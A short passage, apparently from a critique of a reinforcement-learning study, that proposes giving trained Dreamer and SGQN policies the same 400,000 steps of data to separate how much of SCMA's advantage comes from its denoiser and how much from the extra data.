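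A more decisive experiment would start with one set of trained Dreamer and SGQN policies and give both methods the same 400,000 steps of images and rewards. SCMA would use this data to train its denoiser, while SGQN would use it to continue ordinary reinforcement learning. Testing the policies before, during and after adaptation, in the clean and changed scenes, would show how much of SCMA's lead comes from the denoiser and how much from the extra data.
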